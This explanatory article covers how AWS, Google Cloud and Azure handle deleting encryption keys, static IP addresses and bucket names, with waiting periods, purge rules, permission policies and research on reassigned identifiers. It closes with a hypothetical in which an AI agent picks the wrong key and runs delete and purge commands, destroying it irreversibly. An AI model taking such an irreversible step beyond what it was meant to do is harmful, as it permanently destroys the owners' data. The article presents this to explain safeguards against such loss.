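# Waiting periods and permanent loss when deleting cloud keys, IP addresses and names

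## What is lost when a key, an address or a name is deleted

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and network services over the internet. The main providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Their customers hold entries in the provider's systems and own almost no physical equipment. These entries include virtual servers and disks, encryption keys, buckets (containers for files), public internet addresses and domain names. Creating or deleting an entry usually takes seconds.

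The consequences of a deletion depend heavily on what is deleted. A customer who deletes an encryption key by mistake usually has some days or weeks to restore it. After that, everything the key protected is permanently unreadable. Giving up an internet address destroys no files, but another customer may hold the address an hour later and receive messages meant for its former holder.

### The call that deletes

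A provider's web pages sit on top of an application programming interface (API), a fixed list of operations that a program may request through API calls. At AWS, a signed call contains the service's network address, an action's name and parameters, the date and time, and a signature calculated from the sender's secret credentials. AWS repeats the calculation and grants or denies access. A request to delete a key differs from a request to list keys in little more than the action's name.

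Ordinary software has long sent such calls, and AI agents now send them too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out with tools. In July 2025, AWS released an open-source server that let a model turn plain-language requests into API calls (AWS, 2025). On 6 May 2026, it opened a version that it hosts itself, the AWS MCP Server, to all customers (AWS, 2026). MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, which AWS describes as an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

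According to AWS's launch announcement, one tool in that server can run any of the more than 15,000 operations in the AWS API under the user's existing credentials, and another lets the agent write a short script that chains several calls together. The agent needs the same permissions as a direct call, so if an engineer may delete keys, an agent using the engineer's credentials may delete them too, unless a rule forbids it. AWS marks every call that comes through its own MCP servers, so a policy can deny deletions to agents and still allow them to people. Calls that an agent sends by another route, such as the ordinary command line, do not carry the mark.

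### How a small key controls a large disk

An encryption key is a string of random bits. According to AWS's *About data encryption*, each key should be unpredictable and unique. The keys that matter most here are 256 bits (32 bytes) long. Anyone with the key can turn the scrambled data, called ciphertext, back into the original. Without it, the only option in practice is to guess among 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying them all would take more than 10^51 years.

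A key management service (KMS) holds such keys and uses them on request without handing them out. AWS KMS keys never leave the service's specialised security hardware unencrypted, so anyone who wants to use one must call the service. This protects the keys from theft, but it also means that customers have no backup copy of a key the service generated.

Passing a whole disk through a remote service would be slow, and the services do not allow it anyway: Google Cloud's accepts at most 64 KiB per request. Providers therefore use two layers of keys, an arrangement with the name envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the data, and the KMS key encrypts only the data key. With *m* for the data, *d* for the data key and *k* for the KMS key, the system computes

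*c* = Encrypt(*d*, *m*) and *e* = Encrypt(*k*, *d*)

and stores the pair (*e*, *c*). To read the data, it first recovers *d* from *e* with the help of *k*, then *m* from *c* with the help of *d*. The plain data key *d* is not in storage at all.

AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* follows the same scheme through the life of a virtual disk:

1. The customer creates a disk and chooses a KMS key for it. The server service sends KMS a request for a data key.
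2. KMS generates the data key, encrypts it under the KMS key and returns only the encrypted copy, which AWS stores with the disk's metadata.
3. When the customer attaches the disk to a server, KMS decrypts that copy and sends the plain data key to the server service.
4. The hardware under the server keeps the plain data key in memory and encrypts everything that passes to the disk.
5. When the customer detaches the disk, AWS removes the plain data key from the hardware.

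While the disk is detached, the only surviving copy of its data key is encrypted, and only the KMS key can decrypt it. If the KMS key is deleted, the ciphertext remains on the disk but can't be decrypted. This is true for a disk of any size, because the data key is always 32 bytes.

Deleting one KMS key can make the data on many disks unrecoverable. AWS gives each disk its own data key, but one KMS key can encrypt many of these data keys, and Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* recommends having fewer top-level keys than data keys. If a company keeps 500 two-terabyte disks under a single KMS key, it loses a petabyte of data when it deletes that key.

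Backups of an encrypted disk usually become unreadable when its KMS key is deleted. A snapshot is a copy of a disk at one moment, and a snapshot of an encrypted disk is always under the same key as the disk. Thirty daily snapshots protect against a broken disk or a bad software update, but not against the loss of the key. A backup stays readable only if somebody made it under a different key, or without encryption, while the first key still worked. Cloudaware's *AWS KMS keys should not be deleted unintentionally* therefore advises owners to decrypt meaningful data or re-encrypt it under a new key before the old one is deleted.

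Because of the two layers, losing a KMS key may not cause an immediate failure. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives an example in which a KMS key becomes unusable while a disk is attached to a running server. The server keeps reading and writing because its hardware already holds the plaintext data key. The failure comes later, when someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again. A database could therefore keep running after its key was destroyed. While the disk stayed attached, the database's operators could in principle still copy the files elsewhere, but only if they knew they needed to.

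### Identifiers that outsiders write down

Internet addresses and names matter because other people have copied them, although they hold no data themselves. A static IP address is a public numerical address reserved for one customer until that customer gives it up. A bucket's name appears in the web links to its files. Names in the Domain Name System (DNS), such as example.com, lead to IP addresses or other names through records that the domain's owner maintains.

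A business partner may add the static address to a firewall rule that lets traffic from that address through. A programmer may write the bucket name into an installation script that thousands of people run. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) calls IP addresses "security principals" because control of an address can bring access to restricted systems, a good or bad reputation, and other people's sensitive data.

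Deleting the original does not change these copies. A copy that still points to something its owner no longer holds is a dangling reference. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case. The owner of foo.com has a DNS record that points to the address 1.2.3.4, shuts down the service there and gives the address back, but forgets to delete the record. Whoever obtains 1.2.3.4 next receives every request to foo.com.

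### Destruction and reassignment

Deletion can cause two kinds of loss. The first is destruction, after which nobody has the thing. A deleted AWS KMS key is the clearest example. AWS cannot recover it, and even a customer who supplied the key material and kept a copy cannot rebuild a symmetric key (one that both encrypts and decrypts), because KMS ties each ciphertext to metadata unique to the original key. The second is reassignment, in which the address or name still exists but someone else holds it. The new holder then receives the traffic, and often the trust, that outsiders meant for the previous holder.

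In The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*, Benjamin Harris, who runs the security company watchTowr, compared reassignment to buying a house and finding letters to the previous owners in the mailbox, some of them from governments and militaries. Two experiments suggest that the comparison is fair.

For *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022), researchers rented over 3 million servers in one AWS region during 101 days in 2021 and received 1.5 million different IP addresses, 56% of the available pool. Cloud services sent more than 5 million messages to these addresses, many containing sensitive data such as financial transactions, locations and personal details. The researchers also found 5,446 domains they could have exploited because the domains' records still pointed to addresses they now held.

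watchTowr did something similar with names. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* tells how its staff found about 150 bucket names that companies, governments and software projects had abandoned, and registered them by typing them into a form. In two months, at a cost of a little over $400, the buckets received more than 8 million requests, among them requests for software updates, programs and virtual machine images. watchTowr only logged them. A criminal could have answered with malicious files.

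Names look like the easier target. Frieß and colleagues followed a growing set of domains, up to 3.1 million, on 12 cloud platforms for three years and identified 20,904 actual hijacks, none of which involved taking over an IP address. An attacker who wants a particular address has to keep drawing from a large random pool, but can request a particular name directly. However, the study could have missed address takeovers, because it detected hijacks by the malicious content that attackers put on websites. A new holder who only reads incoming traffic would leave no such trace.

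Reassignment can also prevent repairs. Schneier (2025), in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, pointed out that a software maker can no longer send its programs a fix if a stranger has taken over the bucket from which they fetch updates.

### From active through pending to gone

Only some deletions pass through an intermediate state, which providers call by different names. A deletion has at most three stages.

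| | Active | Pending | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in AWS KMS or Google Cloud KMS | Encrypts and decrypts | Unusable, but the owner can cancel | Nobody has the key |
| Static IP address | Carries traffic to its holder | No such stage | In the provider's pool, open to other customers |
| Bucket name shared by all customers | Leads to its holder's files | No such stage | Free for anyone to register |

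The waiting period is the time between a request to delete something and its destruction, during which the owner can cancel the request. It lasts days or weeks for most keys. Soft delete is a broader term for any deletion that hides or disables a resource but keeps it recoverable for a set time. Google Cloud's *Key version states* describes a key version (one generation of key material within a key) as soft deleted when it is "scheduled for destruction". A restored key version is disabled, and its owner must enable it again before anything can use it.

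Purging a soft-deleted resource removes it permanently. The term is used mainly in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for keys and other secrets, where a purge can be a separate request. Releasing a static IP address returns it to the provider's pool. Re-registration happens when a new holder takes a deleted or lapsed name.

A loss is immediate if the former holder cannot be sure of recovery once the call succeeds. It is delayed if it becomes permanent only when nobody cancels the deletion within its waiting period. Whether a loss is immediate or delayed is separate from whether the resource is destroyed or reassigned. Scheduling the deletion of a KMS key leads to delayed destruction, while purging a soft-deleted key destroys it immediately. Releasing an address is an immediate loss even if nobody has taken the address yet. Pauley and colleagues cite a finding that AWS waits 30 minutes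 before reusing an address, but this pause does not guarantee that the former holder can get it back.

A waiting period delays only the point at which the loss becomes permanent. A key stops working as soon as its deletion is pending, so an application that depends on it may fail on the first day. That failure can be useful, because an owner who notices it can still cancel the deletion.

### Why providers delete for good

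There is a strong reason to let customers destroy keys permanently, even though it would seem safer for providers to keep everything. A company that must erase certain records may have copies in snapshots and archives that it would struggle to list, let alone overwrite individually. If all the copies depend on one key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable at once. Cloudaware calls this cryptographic erasure. It works only if the destruction is final, since a provider that could restore the key could also make the records readable again. AWS also mentions more ordinary reasons to delete unused keys, namely their expense, the work of managing them and its limit on how many keys a customer may have.

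IPv4 addresses, the common kind, are scarce. They have 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses worldwide, and the central registry allocated its last unused large block in 2011. Pauley and colleagues regard reuse between customers as a practical necessity, and a provider probably could not retire every address that a customer had held for a few hours.

The case for reissuing bucket names is weaker. In the global namespace, the set of names that all customers share, a bucket name can have up to 63 characters, according to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, so the supply of possible names is practically unlimited. Good names, which are short and easy to guess, are scarce, and AWS acknowledges that teams add random suffixes when the name they want is taken. Harris argued that AWS should never let anyone register a used name again, though he conceded that this might interfere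 with moving buckets between accounts. AWS replied that its service was operating as expected and that the trouble arose when customers deleted buckets that other software still referred to. But it did block the roughly 150 names that watchTowr had found, so it evidently can withhold names. Since March 2026, customers have also been able to choose bucket names that AWS reserves for their account even after deletion. The older names in the global namespace still become available to anyone once their buckets are deleted.

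## Scheduling the deletion of keys in AWS KMS and Google Cloud KMS

AWS and Google Cloud both wait 30 days by default before they destroy a key. On AWS, whoever requests the deletion can choose a different period, and so can cut the time to reverse a mistake to a week. On Google Cloud, the period is chosen when the key is created, and whoever later requests the deletion can't change it.

### Requesting and cancelling a deletion at AWS

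AWS KMS has no operation that deletes a whole key at once. A caller can only schedule the deletion, with an operation named ScheduleKeyDeletion. According to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, the request carries the key's identifier and, optionally, a number of days, PendingWindowInDays, which must lie between 7 and 30. A caller who leaves the number out gets 30. The deletion then runs as follows:

1. KMS checks that the caller has permission and changes the key's state to "pending deletion".
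2. The response gives the date of deletion. From now on, requests to encrypt, decrypt or sign with the key fail.
3. Until that date, anyone with the permission kms:CancelKeyDeletion can cancel.
4. If nobody cancels, KMS deletes the key, its material, its metadata and its aliases, which are the readable names that applications can use instead of the identifier.

The actual waiting period in AWS KMS can be up to 24 hours longer than the one requested. In AWS's example, a seven-day wait was requested at 00:33 GMT on 10 December 2016, and the deletion date in the response converts to midnight at the start of 18 December, almost eight days later. KMS apparently rounded up to the next midnight. AWS advises readers to get a key's exact deletion date from the DescribeKey operation or the "Scheduled deletion date" in its web console, and to note the time zone.

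Many people and programs have permission to schedule a deletion without anyone having considered whether they should. According to AWS's *Control access to key deletion*, any identity with administrator access, or with full access to KMS, can already schedule and cancel deletions. A caller can't delete a key in another AWS account or a key that AWS manages for its services. AWS never deletes a customer's key on its own, although the keys become inaccessible if the customer closes the account.

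While a deletion is pending, AWS KMS refuses most changes to the key. AWS's list of operations that still work doesn't include enabling the key or scheduling its deletion again, so a second request can't shorten the wait. But a caller who also has permission to cancel the deletion can cancel it and schedule a new one with a seven-day wait. On the tenth day of a 30-day wait, this would bring the deletion forward to about day 17. The key's access policy can also still be changed, so the owner can give a colleague permission to cancel, and an intruder with the right permissions could take that permission away.

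AWS's *Cancel key deletion* states that cancelling changes the key's state from "pending deletion" to "disabled", and that someone must then enable the key to use it again. Enabling is a separate operation, EnableKey, with a separate permission. The response to a successful cancellation contains only the key's identifier, not its state. A repair script that stops when the cancellation succeeds will save the key but leave every application that needs it failing.

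### Setting a floor under the caller's choice

A caller who wants a key gone quickly, for good reasons or bad ones, can ask for seven days. The customer can forbid this with a policy condition. AWS policies can test named properties of a request, which AWS calls condition keys (they have nothing to do with encryption keys). The one for the waiting period is kms:ScheduleKeyDeletionPendingWindowInDays. The following statement, placed in a key's policy, refuses every request for fewer than 30 days:

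```
{
  "Sid": "RequireThirtyDayWait",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "NumericLessThanEquals": {
      "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletionPendingWindowInDays": "29"
    }
  }
}
```

The comparison is "less than or equal", so it is easy to be off by one. AWS's own example uses 21, which makes 22 days the shortest wait a caller can get. A request without a specified waiting period still passes the statement above, because the default is 30 days and, according to AWS's *Amazon KMS condition keys*, conditions on a request's parameters also apply to default values.

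A "deny" overrides any permission granted by another policy, so the minimum waiting period applies even to administrators. But anyone who can change the key's policy can remove the statement and then schedule the deletion, so an agent that should be bound by the minimum must not have the kms:PutKeyPolicy permission. A key policy also covers only its own key, so a customer with many keys needs the statement in every key's policy, or a similar rule in the policies that govern users and roles. AWS has a related condition for blocking the deletion of recently used keys.

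### Multi-Region keys, public keys and outside key stores

The standard case is a symmetric key whose material AWS generated and holds in one place. Other keys follow the same deletion procedure, but the outcome can differ.

AWS runs its services in separate geographic areas called Regions, and most keys exist in only one of them. AWS also offers multi-Region keys, which are sets of keys in different Regions that share the same identifier and key material. One key in each set is the primary and the rest are replicas. An owner who deletes a replica by mistake can recreate it from the primary, even after the waiting period has ended, as long as the primary is enabled.

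A primary key can't be deleted while any of its replicas exist. If someone schedules its deletion anyway, the key becomes unusable and enters a state named "pending replica deletion", which can last indefinitely. The response gives no deletion date, because the countdown starts only once the last replica has been deleted, not merely scheduled for deletion. Until then, the key's record shows the length of the wait instead of a date, according to AWS's *pendingDeletionWindowInDays*. Deleting the whole set therefore takes two consecutive waits, totaling 14 to 60 days plus the extra hours. This makes the set hard to lose through one mistake, but a colleague could delete a forgotten replica months later and unknowingly start the primary's countdown. An owner can leave the primary's Region and keep the replicas by making one of them the new primary.

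In an asymmetric key pair, anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, and only the private key can decrypt it. The private key stays inside KMS, but customers can download the public key and give it to partners or build it into software. Scheduling the key's deletion doesn't affect these copies, so their holders can keep encrypting data, and they get no notice. AWS warns that its alarms and logs can't detect this use because it happens outside KMS. Data loss can therefore continue for years after the deletion, for instance if a hospital's partners go on sending it records that nobody can read, whereas a deleted symmetric key can't encrypt anything new. AWS's logs do show whether anyone downloaded the public key. If someone did, AWS advises the owner to check that no copy is still in use and to consider disabling the key instead of deleting it.

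Some customers keep the key material outside the normal KMS hardware. AWS supports two arrangements for this:

- In a CloudHSM key store, the material sits in a cluster of security devices that belongs to the customer alone. When the waiting period ends, KMS deletes its own entry and then tries to delete the material from the cluster. This can fail, for example if the cluster is disconnected, and KMS never touches the cluster's backups.
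- In an external key store, the material sits in a key manager outside AWS. Deleting the KMS key has no effect on the external key.

Key material that survives the deletion of a KMS key can't be used to recover the data. AWS states that neither the external key nor the CloudHSM key can decrypt the ciphertext by itself, and that a new KMS key in an external store with the same material can't decrypt it either. A customer who has to show that the material is gone must still find and delete every cluster backup that may contain it.

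These stores also let someone bypass AWS's 7-to-30-day waiting period by deleting the key material directly in the cluster or the external manager. The KMS key keeps its state and still appears usable, but every attempt to use it fails. Whether anyone can undo the deletion depends on the cluster's backups or the external manager's own rules.

### Deleting imported key material at once

Customers can also generate key material themselves and import it into an ordinary KMS key. For these keys, AWS offers a second operation, DeleteImportedKeyMaterial, which removes the material without a waiting period and leaves the key's entry in place. According to AWS's *Delete imported key material*, the key's state changes to "pending import" and the key becomes unusable right away. Disks already attached to servers continue to work, as they do when a whole key becomes unusable.

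To reverse the deletion, the owner imports the same material again. This requires a copy outside AWS, because KMS doesn't give material back. For an owner who kept a copy, deleting the material is a harmless emergency stop, and AWS recommends it for this purpose. If there is no copy, the same call is an immediate loss. The two deletions compare as follows:

| | Owner kept a copy of the material | Owner kept no copy |
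|---|---|---|
| Delete the imported material | Reversible by importing it again | Permanent at once |
| Schedule deletion of a symmetric key | Permanent after 7 to 30 days | Permanent after 7 to 30 days |
| Schedule deletion of an asymmetric or HMAC key | Owner can build an equivalent key | Permanent after 7 to 30 days |

HMAC keys produce short codes that prove a message is unaltered. These codes, like the ciphertexts and signatures of asymmetric keys, follow public standards and contain nothing specific to one KMS key, so a new key with the old material can replace the original. The new key will have a different identifier, and the owner must set up its policy and aliases again. Symmetric ciphertexts contain metadata from the original key, so a new key with the same material can't decrypt them.

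Several details make the material easier to lose than the key. Deleting it requires a different permission from scheduling a key's deletion, so a policy that sets a 30-day minimum wait for the key doesn't apply. A symmetric key can have several generations of material, and losing any one that is permanently part of the key makes the whole key unusable. According to AWS's *delete-imported-key-material*, a caller who doesn't name a generation deletes the current one. If an owner sets an expiry date when importing material, AWS deletes it automatically on that date. Material can also be deleted while the key's own deletion is pending, and an owner who then cancels the key's deletion would still have to import the material again.

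Deleting material from one key in a multi-Region set usually doesn't affect the material in the others, so the data should remain readable in another Region. But if the primary key loses new material that is still waiting for its first rotation, the replicas lose it too.

### Destroying a key version at Google Cloud

Google Cloud KMS stores key material one level below the key, in the key's versions. Key rings group keys, and rotating a key adds a new version. Each destroy call applies to one version, so destroying all the material in a key with twelve versions takes twelve calls.

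Only the primary version of a symmetric key encrypts new data. Every ciphertext records which version produced it, and Google Cloud needs that version to decrypt it. Destroying an old version therefore makes the data it encrypted unreadable, while new data can still be encrypted and decrypted. Someone who tests an application after the call by saving and reopening a file will find nothing wrong.

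Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* sets out the procedure:

1. The caller names the version in a "destroy" request. The request has no field for a waiting period.
2. The version's state changes to "scheduled for destruction", and attempts to use it fail.
3. During the waiting period, a caller with the right permission can restore it. The version then becomes "disabled" and needs enabling, as at AWS.
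4. When the period ends, the state changes to "destroyed". The customer can no longer recover the material, although it can remain in Google's systems and backups for up to 45 more days.

In the web console, a person must type the key's name before the request is sent. The API has no such step to help catch a request from an agent or script that names the wrong key. Google also warns that destroying a key can sometimes permanently delete resources that the key protected. Restoring the key would not bring those resources back.

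In Google Cloud KMS, each key has its own waiting period, which its creator sets in the destroy_scheduled_duration field. The customer cannot change it later. The default is 30 days, the minimum is 24 hours and the maximum is 120 days, except that keys that accept only imported material can have a period of zero. With a period of zero, a single destroy request has the same effect as AWS's deletion of imported material, since only someone with a copy of the material can undo it.

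Since September 2021, Google Cloud customers who kept a copy of the original key material have been able to restore a destroyed key version by importing the material into it, even for symmetric keys. On AWS, the same customers would permanently lose their data once the whole key was deleted.

Google Cloud customers can also keep their keys in an outside key manager. If the customer manages the outside key manually, destroying the key version in Google Cloud doesn't affect it, and Google recommends destroying the Google Cloud version first and the outside key afterwards. If Google coordinates the two, it destroys its own version and then sends the outside manager a request to destroy the key there. This means a call to Google Cloud can destroy the outside key, which AWS's external key stores don't allow.

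### Twenty-four hours or thirty days

Google's instructions are inconsistent about how long a destroyed key version remains recoverable. The command's reference page, *gcloud kms keys versions destroy*, is marked as updated on 27 May 2026 and still gives 24 hours. Comments in the sample programs also give 24 hours, on the same page that gives 30 days as the default.

Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS release notes* record that the default waiting period was 24 hours until Google raised it to 30 days for keys created from 1 February 2024. Owners of older keys with the default period had until 1 May 2024 to opt out, and Google then moved the remaining keys to 30 days. Customers can't change the period on existing keys themselves. The period is still 24 hours for keys whose owners opted out or whose creators chose 24 hours, the minimum.

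Both errors are possible, and they differ in cost. A person who believes the command reference may give up on a version on the second day, when there are still four weeks to restore it. A person who trusts the new default may wait until Monday to restore a version that was gone by Saturday. An AI agent that learned the command from either page could repeat the wrong figure with confidence, so the only safe course is to look at the key itself. Two commands do this:

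```
gcloud kms keys describe KEY --keyring=RING --location=LOCATION
gcloud kms keys versions describe VERSION --key=KEY --keyring=RING --location=LOCATION
```

The first command shows the waiting period in seconds, under destroyScheduledDuration. A value of 2592000s is 30 days, and 86400s is 24 hours. The best time to check this is before anyone destroys a key version. For a version already scheduled for destruction, the second command shows the exact date and time under destroyTime.

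### Organization policies

Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* describes two rules that customers have been able to apply since November 2023 to a whole organization, or to a folder or project within it.

One rule lets an administrator set a minimum waiting period of 7, 15, 30, 60, 90 or 120 days for new keys. Existing keys keep their periods, even if those are only 24 hours, so an administrator who turns on the rule still has to search for older keys with short periods. No rule sets a maximum, so a customer who promises quick erasure can't use these policies to guarantee it.

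The other rule requires that a version be disabled before anyone can schedule its destruction. By itself, this adds only one more call, which an agent with full permissions could easily make. The rule offers much stronger protection if no user holds both cloudkms.cryptoKeyVersions.update, which allows disabling, and cloudkms.cryptoKeyVersions.destroy, because destruction then needs two parties. Google notes that splitting the permissions this way requires custom roles. Its ready-made administrator role includes the permissions to destroy and to restore. A customer could, for example, let an agent disable unused versions and leave their destruction to a person. Everything the agent did would then be reversible, however long it took someone to notice.

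### Google's deletion operation and retired names

Destroying a key and deleting it have been separate operations at Google Cloud since 2 March 2026, when deletion became generally available. According to Google Cloud's *Delete Cloud KMS resources*, destruction removes the key material but leaves an entry in the customer's lists, which deletion then removes.

Deletion in Google Cloud KMS has no waiting period and can't be undone. Its preconditions make it less dangerous than it sounds, because the data is already unreadable by the time deletion is possible. A caller can delete a key version only if the version is already destroyed, or if its creation or import failed. A caller can delete a key only if it has no undeleted versions and no automatic rotation scheduled, and if it wasn't created by Autokey, Google's automatic key service. A confused agent that sends "delete" for a working Google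 key will get an error, while "destroy" starts the waiting period before the key material is destroyed. In AWS KMS, the operation that destroys the key material is called "deletion".

After a customer deletes a key, nobody can use its name again in the same project. Google keeps a list of these names, which it calls retired resources, so that two different keys never share an identifier. A script that rebuilds a system using fixed key names will therefore fail when it tries to create a deleted key again. But a key ring's name can be reused about 5 to 10 minutes after the key ring is deleted.

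Successfully imported key versions can't be deleted, even after they are destroyed. Google gives no reason, but it is probably that the owner needs the entry to import the material again. Deleting a destroyed version doesn't save money, because Google doesn't bill for destroyed versions. It only shortens the list, so a customer who has any doubt can leave the old entries in place.

### Who sets the waiting period

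| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS |
|---|---|---|
| What one call destroys | A whole key | One key version |
| Who sets the waiting period | The caller, at each deletion | The key's creator, once |
| Default | 30 days | 30 days |
| Range | 7 to 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days; from zero for import-only keys |
| How to set a higher minimum | Policy condition, also for existing keys | Organization policy, for new keys only |
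| State after cancellation or restoration | Disabled | Disabled |

Google's arrangement is safer at the moment of deletion because an intruder with stolen credentials, or an agent that has misunderstood its task, can't choose how long the owner has to react. Under AWS's default rules, either could give the owner only seven days.

On the other hand, AWS's arrangement is easier to repair. A customer who discovers the problem can add a policy condition immediately, and it will protect existing keys, however old. At Google Cloud, a key's waiting period can't be changed after the key is created. If an engineer creates a key with a 24-hour period for a test system that gradually becomes the real one, the only remedy is to create a new key with a longer period and re-encrypt all the data under it. Key creation therefore needs attention at Google Cloud, even though it looks harmless and people are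 more likely to hand it over to an agent.

The minimum waiting periods also differ more than the defaults do. AWS requires at least a week's wait before a whole key is deleted, regardless of policy, while a Google Cloud customer without an organization policy may have keys destroyed after a day.

### Short waiting periods against long ones

The main argument for a short waiting period is prompt erasure. A company that destroys a key to make a former customer's records unreadable has not finished while it can still restore the key. At Google Cloud, the key material can exist for the waiting period plus 45 days, or 75 days in total with the default period. A company that has promised to remove every trace within 60 days must use a period of 15 days or less. Even with the 24-hour minimum, complete erasure can take 46 days. A company with a known deadline can also schedule the destruction earlier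 and keep the longer period.

Cost is a much weaker argument for a short waiting period. AWS doesn't charge for a key while its deletion is pending, unless someone cancels the deletion, so a shorter wait saves nothing. A shorter wait also doesn't help against misuse, because the key stops working as soon as its deletion is pending. An intruder who can cancel the deletion could restore the key, but the owner should address that by removing the intruder's permissions.

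The argument for a long waiting period is that mistakes can take a long time to show. AWS points out that a disk attached to a server for months or years makes no calls to KMS in that time, so its key looks unused. Some keys serve a process that runs only once a quarter. A seven-day period can also end while nobody is at work. For example, a deletion scheduled on 23 December is final before the new year.

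Longer waiting periods don't fully solve this either. Thirty days doesn't cover a quarterly process. Google's maximum of 120 days does, but it doesn't cover an annual one, and a disk can stay attached for longer than that. Disabling the key first works better for planned deletions. A disabled key fails in the same way as one pending deletion, but it has no deadline, and the owner can enable it again at any time. For a quarterly process, Google advises keeping the key version disabled until the process has completed successfully. After such a test, the waiting period matters less, so a short one is reasonable.

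Someone who deletes a key by mistake will not have disabled it for a quarter first, so the waiting period may be the only protection, and every extra day gives another chance to notice the mistake. Google recommends its 30-day default unless an application or a regulation requires something else. It also recommends longer minimums where an unwanted destruction would do more harm, as with production data, and suggests shorter ones for development and testing. That division seems right, but a short period also suits keys that exist only so that deleting them erases data, such as a separate key for each customer, as long as no other data depends on the same key. The owner of such a key has already decided when the data should go.

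## Deleting, recovering and purging in Azure Key Vault

By default, Azure permanently destroys a deleted key after 90 days, compared with 30 days for AWS and Google Cloud. An Azure customer can destroy the key sooner by sending a second request, called a purge, which takes effect immediately. Purge protection on the vault prevents this, but it is off by default.

### A vault and its contents

Azure Key Vault keeps three kinds of objects in containers called vaults:

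- Keys, which the service uses on request, much as AWS KMS and Google Cloud KMS do.
- Secrets, such as database passwords, which the service hands to any caller with the right permission.
- Certificates, which prove the identity of a website or program.

A caller can delete one object or the whole vault with everything in it. Deleting a key deletes all its versions, whereas each destroy call at Google Cloud destroys only one. Microsoft's *Provide access to Key Vault keys, certificates, and secrets* recommends a separate vault for each application in each environment, such as testing or production. This limits the loss to one application's objects if somebody deletes the wrong vault, whereas a company with a single large vault could lose the objects of all its applications.

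The damage also depends on the kind of object. An administrator can usually set a new database password to replace a lost one, and a certificate's issuer can issue another certificate, but data encrypted under a lost key stays unreadable.

### From deletion to purge

Vaults and the objects in them go through the same states, which Microsoft describes as follows:

1. A caller deletes the key, secret, certificate or vault. It enters the soft-deleted state, and requests to use it fail.
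2. While it is soft-deleted, callers with the right permissions can list it, recover it or purge it, and nothing else. For a deleted vault, Azure keeps a placeholder with the information needed for recovery, and also keeps the vault's DNS record.
3. Recovering it reverses the deletion.
4. Purging it destroys it immediately and permanently.
5. If nobody does either, Azure purges it when the waiting period ends.

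Microsoft calls this waiting period the retention period. Whoever creates the vault sets it to between 7 and 90 days, and nobody can change it afterwards. The same period applies to the vault and every object in it. As with keys at Google Cloud, a short period chosen for testing still applies if the vault later holds production keys.

Customers can't turn soft delete off, but this is more recent than it might seem. Microsoft introduced soft delete in 2016 as an option. Valon_Kolica (2020), in *Breaking Change*, announced for Microsoft that every vault would have it by the end of that year. According to Tenable's *8.3.5 Ensure 'Purge protection' is set to 'Enabled'*, a security check for Azure customers, Microsoft only completed the change in February 2025. Microsoft's own pages still warn that deleting a key from a vault without soft delete is permanent. Such vaults should no longer exist,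 but one command is enough to make sure, and it also shows the other two settings:

```
az keyvault show --name VAULT --query "properties.{softDelete:enableSoftDelete, days:softDeleteRetentionInDays, purgeProtection:enablePurgeProtection}"
```

An empty value for purge protection means that it is off.

The rules for soft delete and purging didn't change in 2026. Microsoft's list of new Key Vault features includes no change to the retention period or the default for purge protection. In *Key Vault*, an analyst's note last updated in August 2026, Miller (2023) describes the service as largely in maintenance mode. However, the way new vaults control access did change, and this affects who can purge.

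### Roles and access policies

Key Vault has two permission systems. In the older one, each vault has a list of access policies, which state what each person or program may do with its keys, secrets and certificates. Delete, recover and purge are separate permissions. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview*, nobody has the purge permission by default, not even the owner of the subscription (the account that contains the vault).

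In the newer system, Azure role-based access control (RBAC), the customer assigns ready-made or custom roles. Microsoft made RBAC the default for vaults created with version 2026-02-01 or later of the API that manages vaults. It will retire the older versions on 27 February 2027. Existing vaults keep their current access system until someone changes it, and a customer can still choose access policies for a new vault.

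The ready-made roles combine permissions that access policies keep apart. In a vault that uses RBAC, they allow the following, according to the definitions in Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Security* and Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Privileged*:

| Role | Keys in the vault | The vault itself |
|---|---|---|
| Key Vault Crypto Officer | Delete, recover, purge | None of these |
| Key Vault Administrator | Delete, recover, purge | None of these |
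| Key Vault Contributor | None of these | Delete, recover |
| Key Vault Purge Operator | None of these | Purge |
| Contributor | None of these | Delete, recover, purge |
| Owner | None, until it assigns itself another role | Delete, recover, purge |

The Contributor role deserves the most attention because companies often give it to people and programs that set up cloud systems. A Contributor can't encrypt files with a key in such a vault, but can delete the vault and then purge it. The role allows every management action except a short list of exclusions, and purging a vault isn't on that list, although Microsoft states that "in general" only the subscription's owner or a Key Vault Purge Operator can purge a vault. The Key Vault Contributor role excludes purging, so it is safer for an agent that only has to manage vaults.

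Access policies only weakly separate delete from purge. They are part of the vault's settings, so anyone who can edit the vault can add the purge permission to their own entry. RBAC prevents this because assigning roles requires a permission that neither kind of Contributor has. Switching an RBAC vault back to access policies requires the same permission, so Contributors can't do that either.

For an agent that has to manage keys, a custom role can leave out purging:

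```
{
  "Name": "Key Officer Without Purge",
  "Description": "Manage keys but never purge them",
  "Actions": [],
  "DataActions": ["Microsoft.KeyVault/vaults/keys/*"],
  "NotDataActions": ["Microsoft.KeyVault/vaults/keys/purge/action"],
  "AssignableScopes": ["/subscriptions/SUBSCRIPTION_ID"]
}
```

"NotDataActions" only removes purging from the permissions this one role grants. Unlike a "deny" statement at AWS, it doesn't prohibit purging, so an agent that also holds the Crypto Officer role can still purge.

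### Two calls against one key

Suppose an agent holds the Key Vault Crypto Officer role and has the task of removing unused keys. The vault has the default 90-day retention period and no purge protection. The agent picks the wrong key and runs two commands:

```
az keyvault key delete --vault-name VAULT --name KEY
az keyvault key purge --vault-name VAULT --name KEY
```

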